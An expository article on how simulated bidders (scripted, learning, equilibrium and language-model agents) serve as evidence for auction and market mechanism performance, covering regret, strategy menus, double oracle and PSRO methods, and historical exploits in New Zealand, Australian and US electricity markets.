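# Simulated strategic participants as evidence for how a mechanism will perform

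## What simulated participants are and what they are asked to prove

A simulated participant is a program that takes the place of a person or a firm in a test of a mechanism. In economics, a mechanism is any set of rules that turns the bids, reports or offers participants submit into an allocation and payments. Auctions are the standard example, and the schemes that match pupils to schools or junior doctors to hospitals are also mechanisms. Before a mechanism is used, its designers want to know how well it will perform and whether someone will find a way to game it.

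Simulation is attractive because other evidence is scarce. Governments sell radio frequencies to telecoms companies in spectrum auctions, but a country holds one only every few years, the rules tend to change from one to the next, and the manual can run past 50 pages (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024, *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Experiments with paid volunteers are slow and expensive, whereas Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 simulated bidders for less than $400. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, used extensive simulations to revisit the design of a very large sale, the US "incentive auction" of 2016–17, in which the federal regulator bought frequencies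 back from television stations.

Real participants may not bid as the programs did. How much this matters depends on the kind of program and on what the designer wants to conclude from the simulation.

### Three auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises and bidders drop out when they choose. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out.

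Suppose a bidder values a painting at $100. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids $90 and the best rival bid is $95, she misses a gain of $5. If she bids $110 and the best rival bid is $105, she wins and loses $5. If the best rival bid isn't between her bid and $100, she does as well as she would have by bidding $100. So she should bid $100, whatever the others do. The economist William Vickrey made this argument in 1961. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) compares this with a first-price auction, where no such strategy exists because a lower bid reduces both the price and the chance of winning, and the right balance depends on how the others bid.

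Game theory has exact words for this. A best response is the strategy that earns a participant most, given what the others do. A combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others is an equilibrium. Regret measures the distance from that state: it is the most a participant could gain by switching alone to another strategy. In the notation of Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, the regret of participant i is

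max over s′ of u_i(s′, s_−i) − u_i(s_i, s_−i)

where u_i is the participant's payoff, s_i the present strategy, s′ any alternative and s_−i the strategies of everyone else. In an equilibrium it is zero for all.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if, within the game as modelled, reporting one's true preferences is always a best response. The second-price auction and the ascending clock auction are both strategy-proof when bidders know their own values. In the clock auction, the honest strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value. The restriction to the modelled game matters because, as Li (2017) notes in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, the theory treats the mechanism as the whole interaction and so assumes that participants cannot pay one another or damage one another's property afterwards.

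### A benchmark with two bidders

A first-price auction with two bidders is the smallest interesting case, and it can be solved exactly. Each bidder has a random value, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and knows only their own. Suppose the rival bids half their value. The rival's bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/2, so a bid of b in that range wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v gains v − b by winning, so the expected gain is 2b(v − b). This is largest when its derivative, 2v − 4b, is zero, which happens at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. *First-price and second-price auctions* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) proves the same result without calculus. The textbook chapter *Auctions* derives the equilibrium bid for N bidders, which is (N − 1)/N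 of one's value, so bidders bid closer to their values as the number of rivals grows.

The two auctions raise the same revenue on average. Of two random numbers between 0 and 1, the larger averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3. In the first-price auction, the seller collects half the larger value, which averages 1/3. In the second-price auction, bidders bid their true values and the seller collects the smaller one, which also averages 1/3. This is an instance of the revenue-equivalence theorem, which covers bidders who are indifferent to risk and whose values are independent draws from one distribution. Vickrey had already found that either auction can raise more when some bidders tend to have higher values than others.

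Regret is just as easy to compute here. If both bidders bid their full values under first-price rules, neither gains anything, because the winner pays what the object is worth to them. A bidder with value v who alone switched to bidding v/2 would win with probability v/2 and gain v/2 when they won, for an expected gain of v²/4. The regret is therefore 0.16 for a bidder whose value is 0.8, and 1/12 on average over all values. Under second-price rules, the same bids have zero regret.

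### Four kinds of simulated participant

The simplest simulated participant follows a script, a formula written in advance. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, barred only from selling below cost or buying above value. The market still captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Because the programs had no strategy, Gode and Sunder could credit most of that efficiency to the structure of the market. Other researchers use scripts to forecast how real bidders will behave. A common script is myopic bidding, in which the program asks each round for whatever suits it best at current prices and ignores later rounds. Researchers who rely on such a forecast assume that real bidders follow the formula and will keep following it under new rules.

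Learning algorithms start without a formula and adjust their choices according to past results. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each possible bid is worth, usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. Two such bidders, each valuing the object at 1, competed in a million consecutive auctions, and Banchio and Skrzypacz repeated the experiment 1,000 times. In the equilibrium of a single auction of this kind, both bid just below 1, whether the format is first-price or second-price. The second-price bidders reached that level, but the first-price bidders ended at an average of 0.24. When the programs also received the lowest bid that would have won, first-price bids became highly competitive as well. The behaviour model here therefore includes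 how participants learn and what information they receive.

A third approach is to compute equilibrium strategies and have the programs play them. This assumes that participants understand the game, hold correct beliefs about how other people's values are distributed, and can work out a best response. That is perhaps a fair assumption for a telecoms company with a team of consultants, but less so for a parent choosing schools. Equilibria are also hard to compute, and d'Eon and colleagues see little hope of finding exact ones for realistic spectrum auctions. They recommend starting with two or three products and at most ten rounds, and they use learning algorithms to look for approximate equilibria in the smaller game. Banchio and Skrzypacz instead study the learning algorithm as a bidder, on the grounds that advertisers already bid through software.

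The newest kind is the language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses actions based on a text description of the situation. Shah and colleagues gave each model a private value and a single instruction, to maximise expected profit. Researchers who run such tests hope that a model trained on human writing will bid roughly as humans do, mistakes included. But a skilled model may not bid like a human. In the auctions where each bidder knew their own value, GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly at equilibrium, so it made almost no errors to compare with human ones.

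### From the simulated outcome to the deployed one

Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics, divided a market into three parts. In the terms of Smith (2002), in *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, the environment is what participants value, the institution is the rules, and behaviour is what participants choose to do given the other two. With R for rules, E for environment and B for behaviour, a test of a mechanism rests on the resemblance between two lines:

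simulated outcome = f(R′, E′, B′)

deployed outcome = f(R, E, B(R, E))

The primes mark the tester's versions. In the second line, behaviour depends on the rules, but many simulations hold it constant. In the benchmark, if a script bids full value under both formats, the seller averages 2/3 in the first-price auction and 1/3 in the second-price auction. If it bids half of value under both, the averages are 1/3 and 1/6. Any script that submits the same bids under both formats will favour first-price, because the seller then collects the higher of two given bids instead of the lower. Equilibrium bidders adapt to the payment rule, and the two formats then raise the same average revenue, so the twofold advantage comes entirely from holding bids fixed.

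The simulated rules can differ from the real ones because testers simplify them to make the game small enough to run, and because sellers do not always follow the rules they announce. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, study an auctioneer who will break any rule if no single bidder can detect it. The winner of a sealed second-price auction, for example, has to trust that someone really bid the price they are charged. In the paper's setting, the first-price auction is the only sealed-bid format that gives such an auctioneer no reason to cheat.

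In the benchmark environment, bidders know exactly what the object is worth to them. Oil companies bidding for a drilling lease, however, have only their own geological estimates of the same unknown quantity of oil, and each would revise its estimate on seeing a competitor's. A simulation that gives every bidder a private value leaves out the risk of winning because one's estimate was the most optimistic.

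People can depart from the model by behaving differently in two mechanisms that are equivalent in theory. Choosing when to quit a clock auction is strategically the same decision as choosing a second-price bid, so programs that play the honest equilibrium will give identical results in both. But in Li's laboratory experiment, subjects followed the honest strategy significantly more often in the clock auction, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

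Simulation itself adds two further gaps. Wellman and colleagues distinguish the sampling error from averaging payoffs over a finite number of runs from the error caused by limiting the programs to a restricted menu of strategies. Sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. More runs don't reduce any of the other gaps, even in a study that simulates ten million auctions.

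### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a designer can use a simulation to support is that some outcome is possible. One run is enough, provided it follows the real rules. For example, Banchio and Skrzypacz showed that simple programs in first-price auctions can drift into bidding far below value, even with no instruction to collude and no memory of who did what. This result does not show how often real advertisers' software does the same.

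A stronger claim is that mechanism A does better than mechanism B. The simulation can misestimate how well each mechanism performs, as long as the errors do not reverse the difference. The designer needs evidence that the ranking holds under other plausible behaviour models, and it may not. d'Eon and colleagues compared two ways of handling a clock auction when several bidders want to reduce their demand for the same product at once. With learning agents, the rule change substantially altered revenue and auction length. With myopic scripts, a designer would have concluded that it had the opposite effect.

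Shah and colleagues report more hopeful results. They measured the average gap between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. Reconstructing the human figures from published experiments, they found a gap of 24.8% in a first-price auction and 5.6% in a second-price one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all older models without extended reasoning, also strayed further from theory under first-price rules. When five auction formats were ranked by the size of this gap, the rank correlation between GPT-4o and humans was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, five formats is a small sample, and the ranking measures bidding error rather than revenue.

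Claims about size are even harder to support, because there is no second mechanism whose errors could cancel out the first's. If both bidders in the benchmark bid 60% of value instead of 50%, first-price revenue rises from 0.33 to 0.40, so the full error in behaviour carries into the forecast. The language models did poorly by this standard. None matched the human range of deviations in more than two of the five private-value formats. In second-price auctions, where people tend to bid above their value, most of the models that erred bid below it. A designer who wants to predict size has to calibrate the behaviour model by fitting its parameters to observed data, then validate it on data not used in the fitting.

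The strongest claim is that no participant can exploit the rules, meaning profit from a strategy that defeats the rules' purpose. This claim covers every strategy, including those nobody tried, so it needs a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on what any strategy in the modelled game can gain. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) gives one for bidders who each want a single bundle of goods. The method divides the range of possible values into intervals and assigns one bid to each. Within an interval, the payoff from that bid rises linearly with the bidder's value. The best achievable payoff follows a convex curve, which never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. The gap between the best achievable payoff and the payoff from the assigned bid is therefore largest at an end of the interval, so checking both ends is enough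 to limit the gap for every value in between.

Certificates become harder to obtain as auctions grow. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) uses sampling to extend them to a much broader class of auctions, but for general combinatorial auctions, in which bidders compete for packages of items, its bounds grow exponentially with the auction's complexity. A limit on regret also covers only one participant switching strategy alone, so it does not apply to two bidders who agree in advance that one of them will bid zero.

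A failure found in simulation is stronger evidence than a clean run. A single counterexample refutes the claim that nobody can exploit the rules, and the tester can check it by replaying the recorded bids under the real rules and adding up who gained. The failure matters even if typical participants don't resemble the program that found it, because one participant willing to copy the strategy is enough to exploit the rules. The value of a clean run, however, depends on how well the simulated behaviour matches that of real participants. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate for runs with those same programs is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to someone looking for a loophole, because their behaviour is not a random draw from those programs.

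A failure found in simulation can still be a false alarm. The simulator may have a bug, or the strategy that caused the failure may work only because the other programs respond foolishly. When d'Eon and colleagues let bidders know one another's exact values, the auctions often ended in a single round, and they warn that models with this assumption tend to produce coordination that real bidders could not manage. Checking for a false alarm is a limited task that involves rereading the mechanism's rules and testing the strategy against more sensible opponents.

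## Simulations limited to a fixed menu of strategies

The strength of the evidence from a clean run depends partly on which strategies the programs could use. A complete strategy specifies a bid for every value a bidder might have and, in an auction with several rounds, for everything the bidder might see along the way. Testers can't try every such strategy, so they give the simulated participants a short list to choose from, called a strategy menu. A scripted bidder's menu contains only one strategy. A typical menu for a first-price auction contains a few, each of which bids a fixed fraction of the bidder's value, such as 80% or 100%.

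Testers keep menus short because a strategy's payoff depends on what everyone else does, so they have to simulate every combination of strategies. Ten interchangeable bidders choosing from the same ten strategies can produce 92,378 combinations.

### Restricted games and empirical games

A restricted game keeps the rules, participants and payoffs of the full game but lets participants use only the strategies on the menu. An empirical game is an estimate of a restricted game. The tester builds one by simulating each combination of menu strategies many times and entering the average payoffs in a table, then looks for an equilibrium of the estimated game.

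Wellman and colleagues give an example in which three bidders compete for three goods in successive first-price auctions. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of the goods they already hold. After 10,000 runs of every combination, the resulting payoff table has one equilibrium, in which all three bid 30% and earn 51.5 each. A bidder who alone switches to 50% earns 44.2. But the menu has no fraction below 30%, so the simulations didn't test whether 20% would earn more, and there is good reason to widen a menu when the equilibrium is at its edge.

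The size of a participant's regret depends on which alternatives count. Full regret counts every strategy in the full game. Menu regret counts only the strategies on participant i's menu, X_i:

menu regret = max over s′ in X_i of u_i(s′, s_−i) − u_i(s_i, s_−i)

Menu regret is the most a participant could gain by switching to another strategy on the menu, and full regret is the most it could gain by switching to any strategy the mechanism allows. Full regret is never smaller than menu regret, because the full set of strategies includes the menu. In an equilibrium of the restricted game, full regret can be large even though menu regret is zero.

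Sampling error is a separate problem. If every payoff in the table is within ε of its true average, the gain from a switch is off by at most 2ε, because it is the difference between two payoffs. An equilibrium of the table therefore has a regret of at most 2ε in the restricted game. A standard bound in Wellman and colleagues' survey gives the number of runs per combination that achieves this accuracy:

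m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the range of possible payoffs, K is the number of payoffs in the table and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With too few runs, the table can contain spurious equilibria, which are not equilibria of the restricted game. In one of the survey's experiments, many appeared at 100 runs per combination and gradually disappeared as the number of runs rose to 1,000.

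### An 80% menu in the two-bidder benchmark

Take the two-bidder benchmark again, but let the bidders bid only 80% or 100% of value. Suppose both bid 80% under first-price rules. A bidder with value v wins when the rival's value is lower, which has probability v, and keeps 0.2v. The expected profit is 0.2v², and since v² averages 1/3, the average profit is 0.067. The other entries follow in the same way:

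| First-price strategy | Profit if rival bids 80% | Profit if rival bids 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Bid 80% | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Bid 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Bid 50% (not on the menu) | 0.104 | 0.083 |

Under first-price rules, bidding 80% is better than bidding 100% whatever the rival does, so the restricted game has one equilibrium, in which both bid 80%. The seller receives 80% of the higher value, which averages 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533. Under second-price rules with the same menu, both bidders bid 100%, and the seller receives 0.333 on average. The first-price auction therefore raises 60% more revenue in the simulation.

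A bidder can earn more by leaving the menu. The rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, so a bid of b in that range wins with probability b/0.8 and has an expected profit of (v − b)b/0.8. This is largest at b = v/2, where it equals 0.3125v². Averaged over v, that is 0.104, compared with 0.067 in the menu's equilibrium. The full regret of that equilibrium is therefore about 0.037 for each bidder, more than half of what they were earning. In the true equilibrium, both bid half their value, and first-price revenue is 0.333, the same as second-price revenue.

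Simulating more auctions would not reveal the mistake. By the formula above, 115,000 auctions per combination are enough to estimate every payoff on the menu to within 0.001, with 95% confidence. The revenue estimate would also be precise, but still 0.2 too high.

These bidders respond to the rules, unlike a script that submits the same bids under both formats. They shade their bids in the first-price auction and bid honestly in the second-price one. The ranking is wrong because the menu includes the equilibrium strategy for the second-price auction but not the one for the first-price auction. A tester could easily miss this, since offering the same choices in both formats looks like a fair comparison.

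### Menu equilibria with large regret

One might hope that the equilibrium of a restricted game is at least the best guess the menu allows. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show with a small matrix that it can be the worst. Two players each choose strategy 1, 2 or 3. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the negative of each:

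| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Row plays 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Row plays 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the menu contains only strategies 1 and 2. Strategy 2 then does better whatever the opponent does, so both players choose it. In the full game, however, each could gain 5 by switching to strategy 3, for a total regret of 10. If both had played strategy 1, each could have gained only 2, for a total of 4. More generally, if the players use strategy 1 with probabilities p and q, total regret is 10 − 3(p + q), which is highest at the menu's equilibrium. A tester who leaves out strategy 3 would see that strategy 2 beats strategy 1, but not that it loses heavily to strategy 3.

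Wang and colleagues built this matrix by hand as an extreme case, but milder versions occur in ordinary games. They drew random menus of five strategies per player from Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. In five such menus, each menu's equilibrium had a total regret in the full game between 0.39 and 0.78, while the lowest-regret combination they could find in the same menu had between 0.19 and 0.40. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, found a similar pattern in Leduc poker, another simplified form of poker. When they stopped the equilibrium calculation early, the approximate solution had lower regret in the full game than the exact one.

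Theory gives little help in judging how far the solutions found with a particular menu are from those of the full game. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that strong results connecting the two are generally lacking, except in the limit, and that confidence usually has to come from experiments.

### Extending the menu with best responses

The obvious fix is to search for the missing strategies. In the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003, the tester starts with a small menu and computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to that menu, then searches the full game for each player's best response to the others' equilibrium strategies. If a best response earns a player more than their equilibrium strategy does, the tester adds it to the menu and repeats the process. The procedure stops when no player can gain by switching.

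In the 80% example, the search finds that the best response is to bid half one's value. Once this strategy is added to the menu, it earns more than bidding 80% or 100%, whichever menu strategy the rival uses. Against a rival who also bids 50%, for example, it earns 0.167, compared with 0.087 for bidding 80%. Both bidders switch to 50%, the next search finds nothing better, and the revenue estimate drops to the correct 0.333.

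With exact best responses and a finite number of strategies, the method always ends in an equilibrium of the full game, because each round either adds a new strategy or finds that no player can gain by switching. But the number of rounds can be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a game in which two players each name a number. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. If both players start at 0, the best response is 1, then 2, and so on up to the highest number allowed. With 20-digit binary numbers, that takes about a million rounds. Until the last round, each player could still gain 2 points by switching, so regret does not fall as the procedure gets closer to equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice the method tends to reach strong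 strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

Regret can also rise as strategies are added. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies in which a tester who adds them in numerical order gets equilibria with full regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. A tester who stopped after three strategies would report the least stable equilibrium of the four. The double oracle method does better in this game because strategy 4 is the best response to strategy 1, so the method adds it immediately.

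Exact best responses are impractical to compute in most large games. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, search for good responses with reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. In Wang and Wellman's version, each round begins with a fixed mixture of menu strategies for the opponents. The program trains against opponents drawn from that mixture and adds the strategy it learns to the menu. The tester then simulates the new combinations and uses the enlarged table to choose the next mixture. In a three-player poker game, 50 rounds produced 125,000 combinations, and estimating the payoffs of one combination took 1,000 simulated games.

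The choice of mixture matters because repeatedly adding the best response to the current equilibrium may make the search slow. Wang and Wellman construct a game with 1,000 strategies per player in which the full equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 100. When the opponent plays strategy 2, strategy 3 earns 0.200 and strategy 1,000 earns 0.199, so the double oracle method picks strategy 3 and then works through the list. Against an even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, strategy 1,000 earns slightly more than strategy 3, so a tester who trains against the mixture finds it at once. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends this idea by training against several widely spaced mixtures in each round. Very similar mixtures often have the same best response, so spacing them out makes the search more likely to find a new strategy. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution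 for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses the same loop to develop programs instead of neural networks, with the help of language models.

### What an approximate search leaves open

The double oracle guarantee depends on the final search showing that no strategy in the full game does better. When a learning program finds no improvement, there may be none, or the training may have been too short. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, call such a result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that the search found no better strategy with the computing power available. If the program does find a gain, that gain is only a lower limit on regret in the full game. PSRO aimed at equilibria still converges in finite games if each search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists, but this may take far more rounds than is practical.

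Recent convergence results have similar limitations. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) prove an upper bound on regret proportional to √(k/T), where k is the number of strategies discovered and T is the number of learning rounds. The bound holds only if adding strategies does not disrupt the learning too much. It also covers only switches to strategies the procedure has already discovered, so it bounds menu regret but not full regret, which must be measured by other means.

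Some researchers estimate full regret by pooling the strategies from many separate searches and checking whether any of them does better. Wang and colleagues tested this approach in Leduc poker, where they could also compute exact best responses. They ran three search methods three times each and pooled 1,350 strategies per player. Combinations with high full regret often had low regret against the pool. The method that trained against an even mixture of all earlier strategies had lower regret against the pool than the other methods, even though its full regret was higher. Even a large pool is a limited menu, and similar searches can miss the same profitable strategies.

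Where a certificate is available, the tester can search among simplified strategies and still bound the gain from those left out, as in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* gives conditions under which gains measured on a finite set of strategies are close to the true gains. Even an exact search cannot find an action that the simulator does not allow.

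### When a menu from practice is better evidence

A wider search can make a forecast worse, because a learning program that finds the perfect response may be a poor model of bidders who never look for it. If real bidders in the benchmark bid 80% of their value, the menu's forecast of 0.533 is right and the equilibrium forecast of 0.333 is wrong. Wellman and colleagues defend restricted games by arguing that the analysis is directly relevant when the menu represents real-world behaviour. Shah and colleagues' figures show that people stray from theory in first-price auctions.

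Independent teams wrote the trading programs for the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments in simulated markets, so researchers could use menus of strategies that no single tester had invented. The teams often took very different approaches. In the first supply-chain tournament the programs bought far too many parts, and Vorobeychik and colleagues later used simulation to test whether higher storage costs would have prevented this. According to Wellman and colleagues' survey, higher costs reduced the excess, but no setting in the reasonable range eliminated it. Jordan and colleagues used the leading programs from an advertising tournament to study reserve prices, the lowest bids a seller will accept. They recomputed the equilibrium among the programs for each reserve price, so participants could change strategy when the rules changed, but only to another program on the list.

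This defence seems to assume, oddly, that participants are skilled enough to reach the equilibrium of the menu but unable to think of anything outside it. The best answer is probably that copying is easier than inventing. In evolutionary models of games, strategies that earn more than average spread through a population, and nobody needs to calculate an equilibrium. In the benchmark, bidders who start with a mixture of 80% and 100% would all end up at 80% by copying whoever earns more. But if even a few start bidding 50%, they earn more than the rest, others copy them, and revenue falls towards 0.333. The forecast of 0.533 therefore holds only as long as nobody thinks of bidding 50%.

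How long that takes will vary by market. Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to look for new trading strategies in continuous double auctions, where buyers and sellers can trade at any moment. Wellman and colleagues report that the resulting strategies outperformed earlier hand-written ones in several trading games. A menu of hand-written strategies is therefore a weak basis for predicting a market whose participants can run a similar search, but it may work well for a sale in which most people bid once.

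A menu of strategies taken from practice is strongest as evidence about what similar participants will do in the near future. It can support a ranking of two mechanisms if it includes the strategies people would use under each, which are hard to know when one mechanism is new. A revenue forecast also needs data on how often people use each strategy, unless there is good reason to think they will settle at the menu's equilibrium.

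Realism doesn't help support the claim that nobody can exploit the rules, because a single participant with a new strategy is enough to refute it. A profitable switch to another strategy on the menu does count against the mechanism, as long as the gain is too large to be sampling error. Adding strategies to the menu can raise the regret of a given combination but never lower it, so the opportunity will still exist in the full game.

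## Exploits that lie outside the simulated game

A longer search can find strategies missing from the menu that the simulator would accept, like the 50% bid in the 80% example. But it stays inside the game the tester wrote down, which consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and a formula that turns their actions into payoffs. It cannot find exploits that depend on something the simulator has no way to represent, such as a move that a winner can make after the auction closes, a payment from a separate fund, a second market where participants can undo their trades, or an owner who controls several bidders at once.

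Simulation results don't reveal what the simulated game leaves out. Even a certified limit on regret covers only the strategies and payoff formula that the tester supplied. If the real rules allow a move outside that set, or pay participants in a way that the formula omits, the certified limit can be zero even though a real participant could gain a lot by switching strategies.

In the equilibrium of the first-price benchmark, both bidders bid half their value. If the real rules also let a bidder submit many bids and withdraw any of them for free, one bidder could submit closely spaced bids from zero up to her value v. Once the seller publishes the bids, she would withdraw all of hers above the lowest one that beats her rival. If v is above 1/2, she always wins and pays 1/4 on average. If v is below 1/2, she wins with probability 2v and pays v/2 on average when she wins, for an expected profit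 of v². Over all values, her profit averages 0.292, compared with 0.167 in the equilibrium. Whoever wins, the seller collects roughly the rival's bid, so revenue drops from 0.333 to 0.25. Regret measured over every possible single bid would still be zero.

When a simulation misses an exploit, it is sometimes hard to tell whether the participants lack a strategy or the simulated game lacks a part. Klemperer (2002) describes a German spectrum auction of 1999 in which every new bid had to exceed the old one by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1–5 and 20 million on blocks 6–10. Raising 18.18 by 10% gives almost exactly 20, so its only serious rival could read the bids as a proposal that each company take five blocks at the same price. Any simulator that follows the auction's rules would accept those bids, so the game is not missing a part. Scripted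 bidding programs would fail to read the bids as an offer, but a good enough search might find that strategy.

### Too few bidders in New Zealand

New Zealand began selling rights to use radio spectrum in 1990. *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom, 2004) reports that the government followed a consulting firm's advice and used second-price sealed-bid auctions for its first four sales. Consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

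John McMillan, an economist whom the US regulator hired to help evaluate designs for its own spectrum auctions, described two extreme results in 1994. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, the second-highest bid. Another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. McAfee notes in *Auction Design for the Real World* that the government had set no reserve price. Competition could also be thin. For one lot in the official list of bids, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Bids and Regulations*, Telecom bid NZ$500,000, the runner-up NZ$101,000 and the next bidder NZ$1,122. Without the runner-up, Telecom would have paid 99% less.

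This wasn't really an exploit, since a winner could get these prices by bidding honestly. Vickrey showed that honest bidding is best for the bidder, but the seller's revenue depends on how many serious bidders turn up. In the benchmark, a simulation that always includes two bidders gives average second-price revenue of 0.333, and a reserve price of 0.5 raises that to 0.417. The reserve matters most in a case this simulation never tests, when only one bidder turns up. The seller then gets nothing without a reserve and 0.25 on average with one.

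Another problem with the sale of television licences was that the government offered seven nearly identical licences at the same time, each in its own second-price auction. The Totalisator Agency Board, the country's betting agency, bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. The licence it skipped went to a company that bid only NZ$255,124. Sky Network TV won four licences and paid NZ$401,000 for each.

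Second-price auctions are strategy-proof for a single licence, or for several whose values to a bidder don't depend on one another. Suppose a bidder needs only one licence, worth $100 to her, and a second would add nothing. If she bids $100 on each of two licences and the best rival bid on each is $60, she wins both and pays $120. If she bids on only one, she may pick the wrong one. A simulation of one licence at a time would confirm that honest bidding is best but miss this problem, because it leaves out the connection between the auctions. The government later switched to first-price auctions. Milgrom notes that this hid the winners' profits from the public without guaranteeing higher prices, and bidders still had to guess which licences to bid on.

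### Withdrawn bids in Australia

In 1993 Australia held a sealed-bid sale of two satellite pay-television licences. *Inquiry into Australian TV fiasco* (Milliken, 1993) reported that the communications department had waived its usual 5% deposit. Bidders paid a registration fee of A$500, and the winners had a month to raise the money. Two little-known Sydney companies, Hi Vision and Ucom, beat a consortium that included Rupert Murdoch and Kerry Packer. Hi Vision bid A$212 million and Ucom A$177 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Showdown over scandal of satellite TV licences*. The Independent reported that people had generally expected bids of A$60 million to A$90 million.

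At the end of July both companies conceded that they could not pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993). But the bidders had also submitted lower bids, which took the place of the high ones when those were withdrawn. AustLit's *Pay Television* credits a single entrepreneur with winning both licences through successively lower bids, which eventually became low enough to attract an American cable operator with the money to pay. McAfee, citing McMillan, gives the final prices as A$117 million and A$77 million, together half the original total.

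This is the same ladder as in the benchmark, but with real licences. Auction simulations are normally programmed to make the winner pay automatically, so the simulated winner cannot refuse to pay.

The government's financial loss is hard to estimate because the final prices were within or above the expected range, and nobody can say what the same bidders would have offered under stricter rules. The clearer losses were months of delay and a political scandal, in which the responsible minister admitted to a "foul-up" and announced an inquiry.

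In the spectrum auctions that the United States introduced the following year, a bidder who withdrew owed the difference between the withdrawn bid and the eventual price, if that price was lower. Under this rule, dropping from A$212 million to A$117 million would have cost A$95 million in penalties, so the bidder would have paid A$212 million in total and gained nothing from its ladder of bids. But the penalty only deters a bidder who can pay it, so a deposit is needed too. Australia restored the 5% deposit for later bidders.

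### Make-whole payments in California and the Midwest

Electricity markets have more payments that a simulation could leave out. Grid operators in California and the Midwest buy power in a day-ahead auction and then adjust the quantities in a real-time market on the day. They normally pay every plant the market price. If an operator's software schedules a plant whose bid is above that price, the operator also pays the difference, called a "make-whole" payment, so that the plant doesn't lose money by being available.

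*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the US energy regulator FERC, describes 12 strategies a JP Morgan subsidiary used to bid for these payments between September 2010 and November 2012. The company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

JP Morgan controlled old gas-fired plants that usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. One pair of units in southern California could not reliably run below 91 megawatts. The rules allowed a plant to charge up to twice its estimated cost for this minimum output, and JP Morgan charged the maximum, about $8,200 an hour or $90 per megawatt-hour. For output above the minimum, up to about 225 megawatts, it bid the lowest price allowed, minus $30 per megawatt-hour, which meant it offered to pay the grid operator to take the extra power. Averaged over full output, the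 combined offer came to about $19 per megawatt-hour. This looked cheap, so the grid operator's software often accepted it.

In the real-time market, JP Morgan then bid about 20% above the day-ahead price to buy back the extra power. When this worked, the plant ran at its minimum. One factor in the make-whole formula measured how much of the extra power a plant had actually produced, and it now fell to zero. That largely cancelled the deduction that the minus-$30 bids would otherwise have caused. It also let JP Morgan collect the full $90 for the minimum output on top of the market revenue for the same power. FERC gives the figures for one unit on 22 September 2010:

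| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Real-time purchases | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent and other fixed costs | $125,382 |

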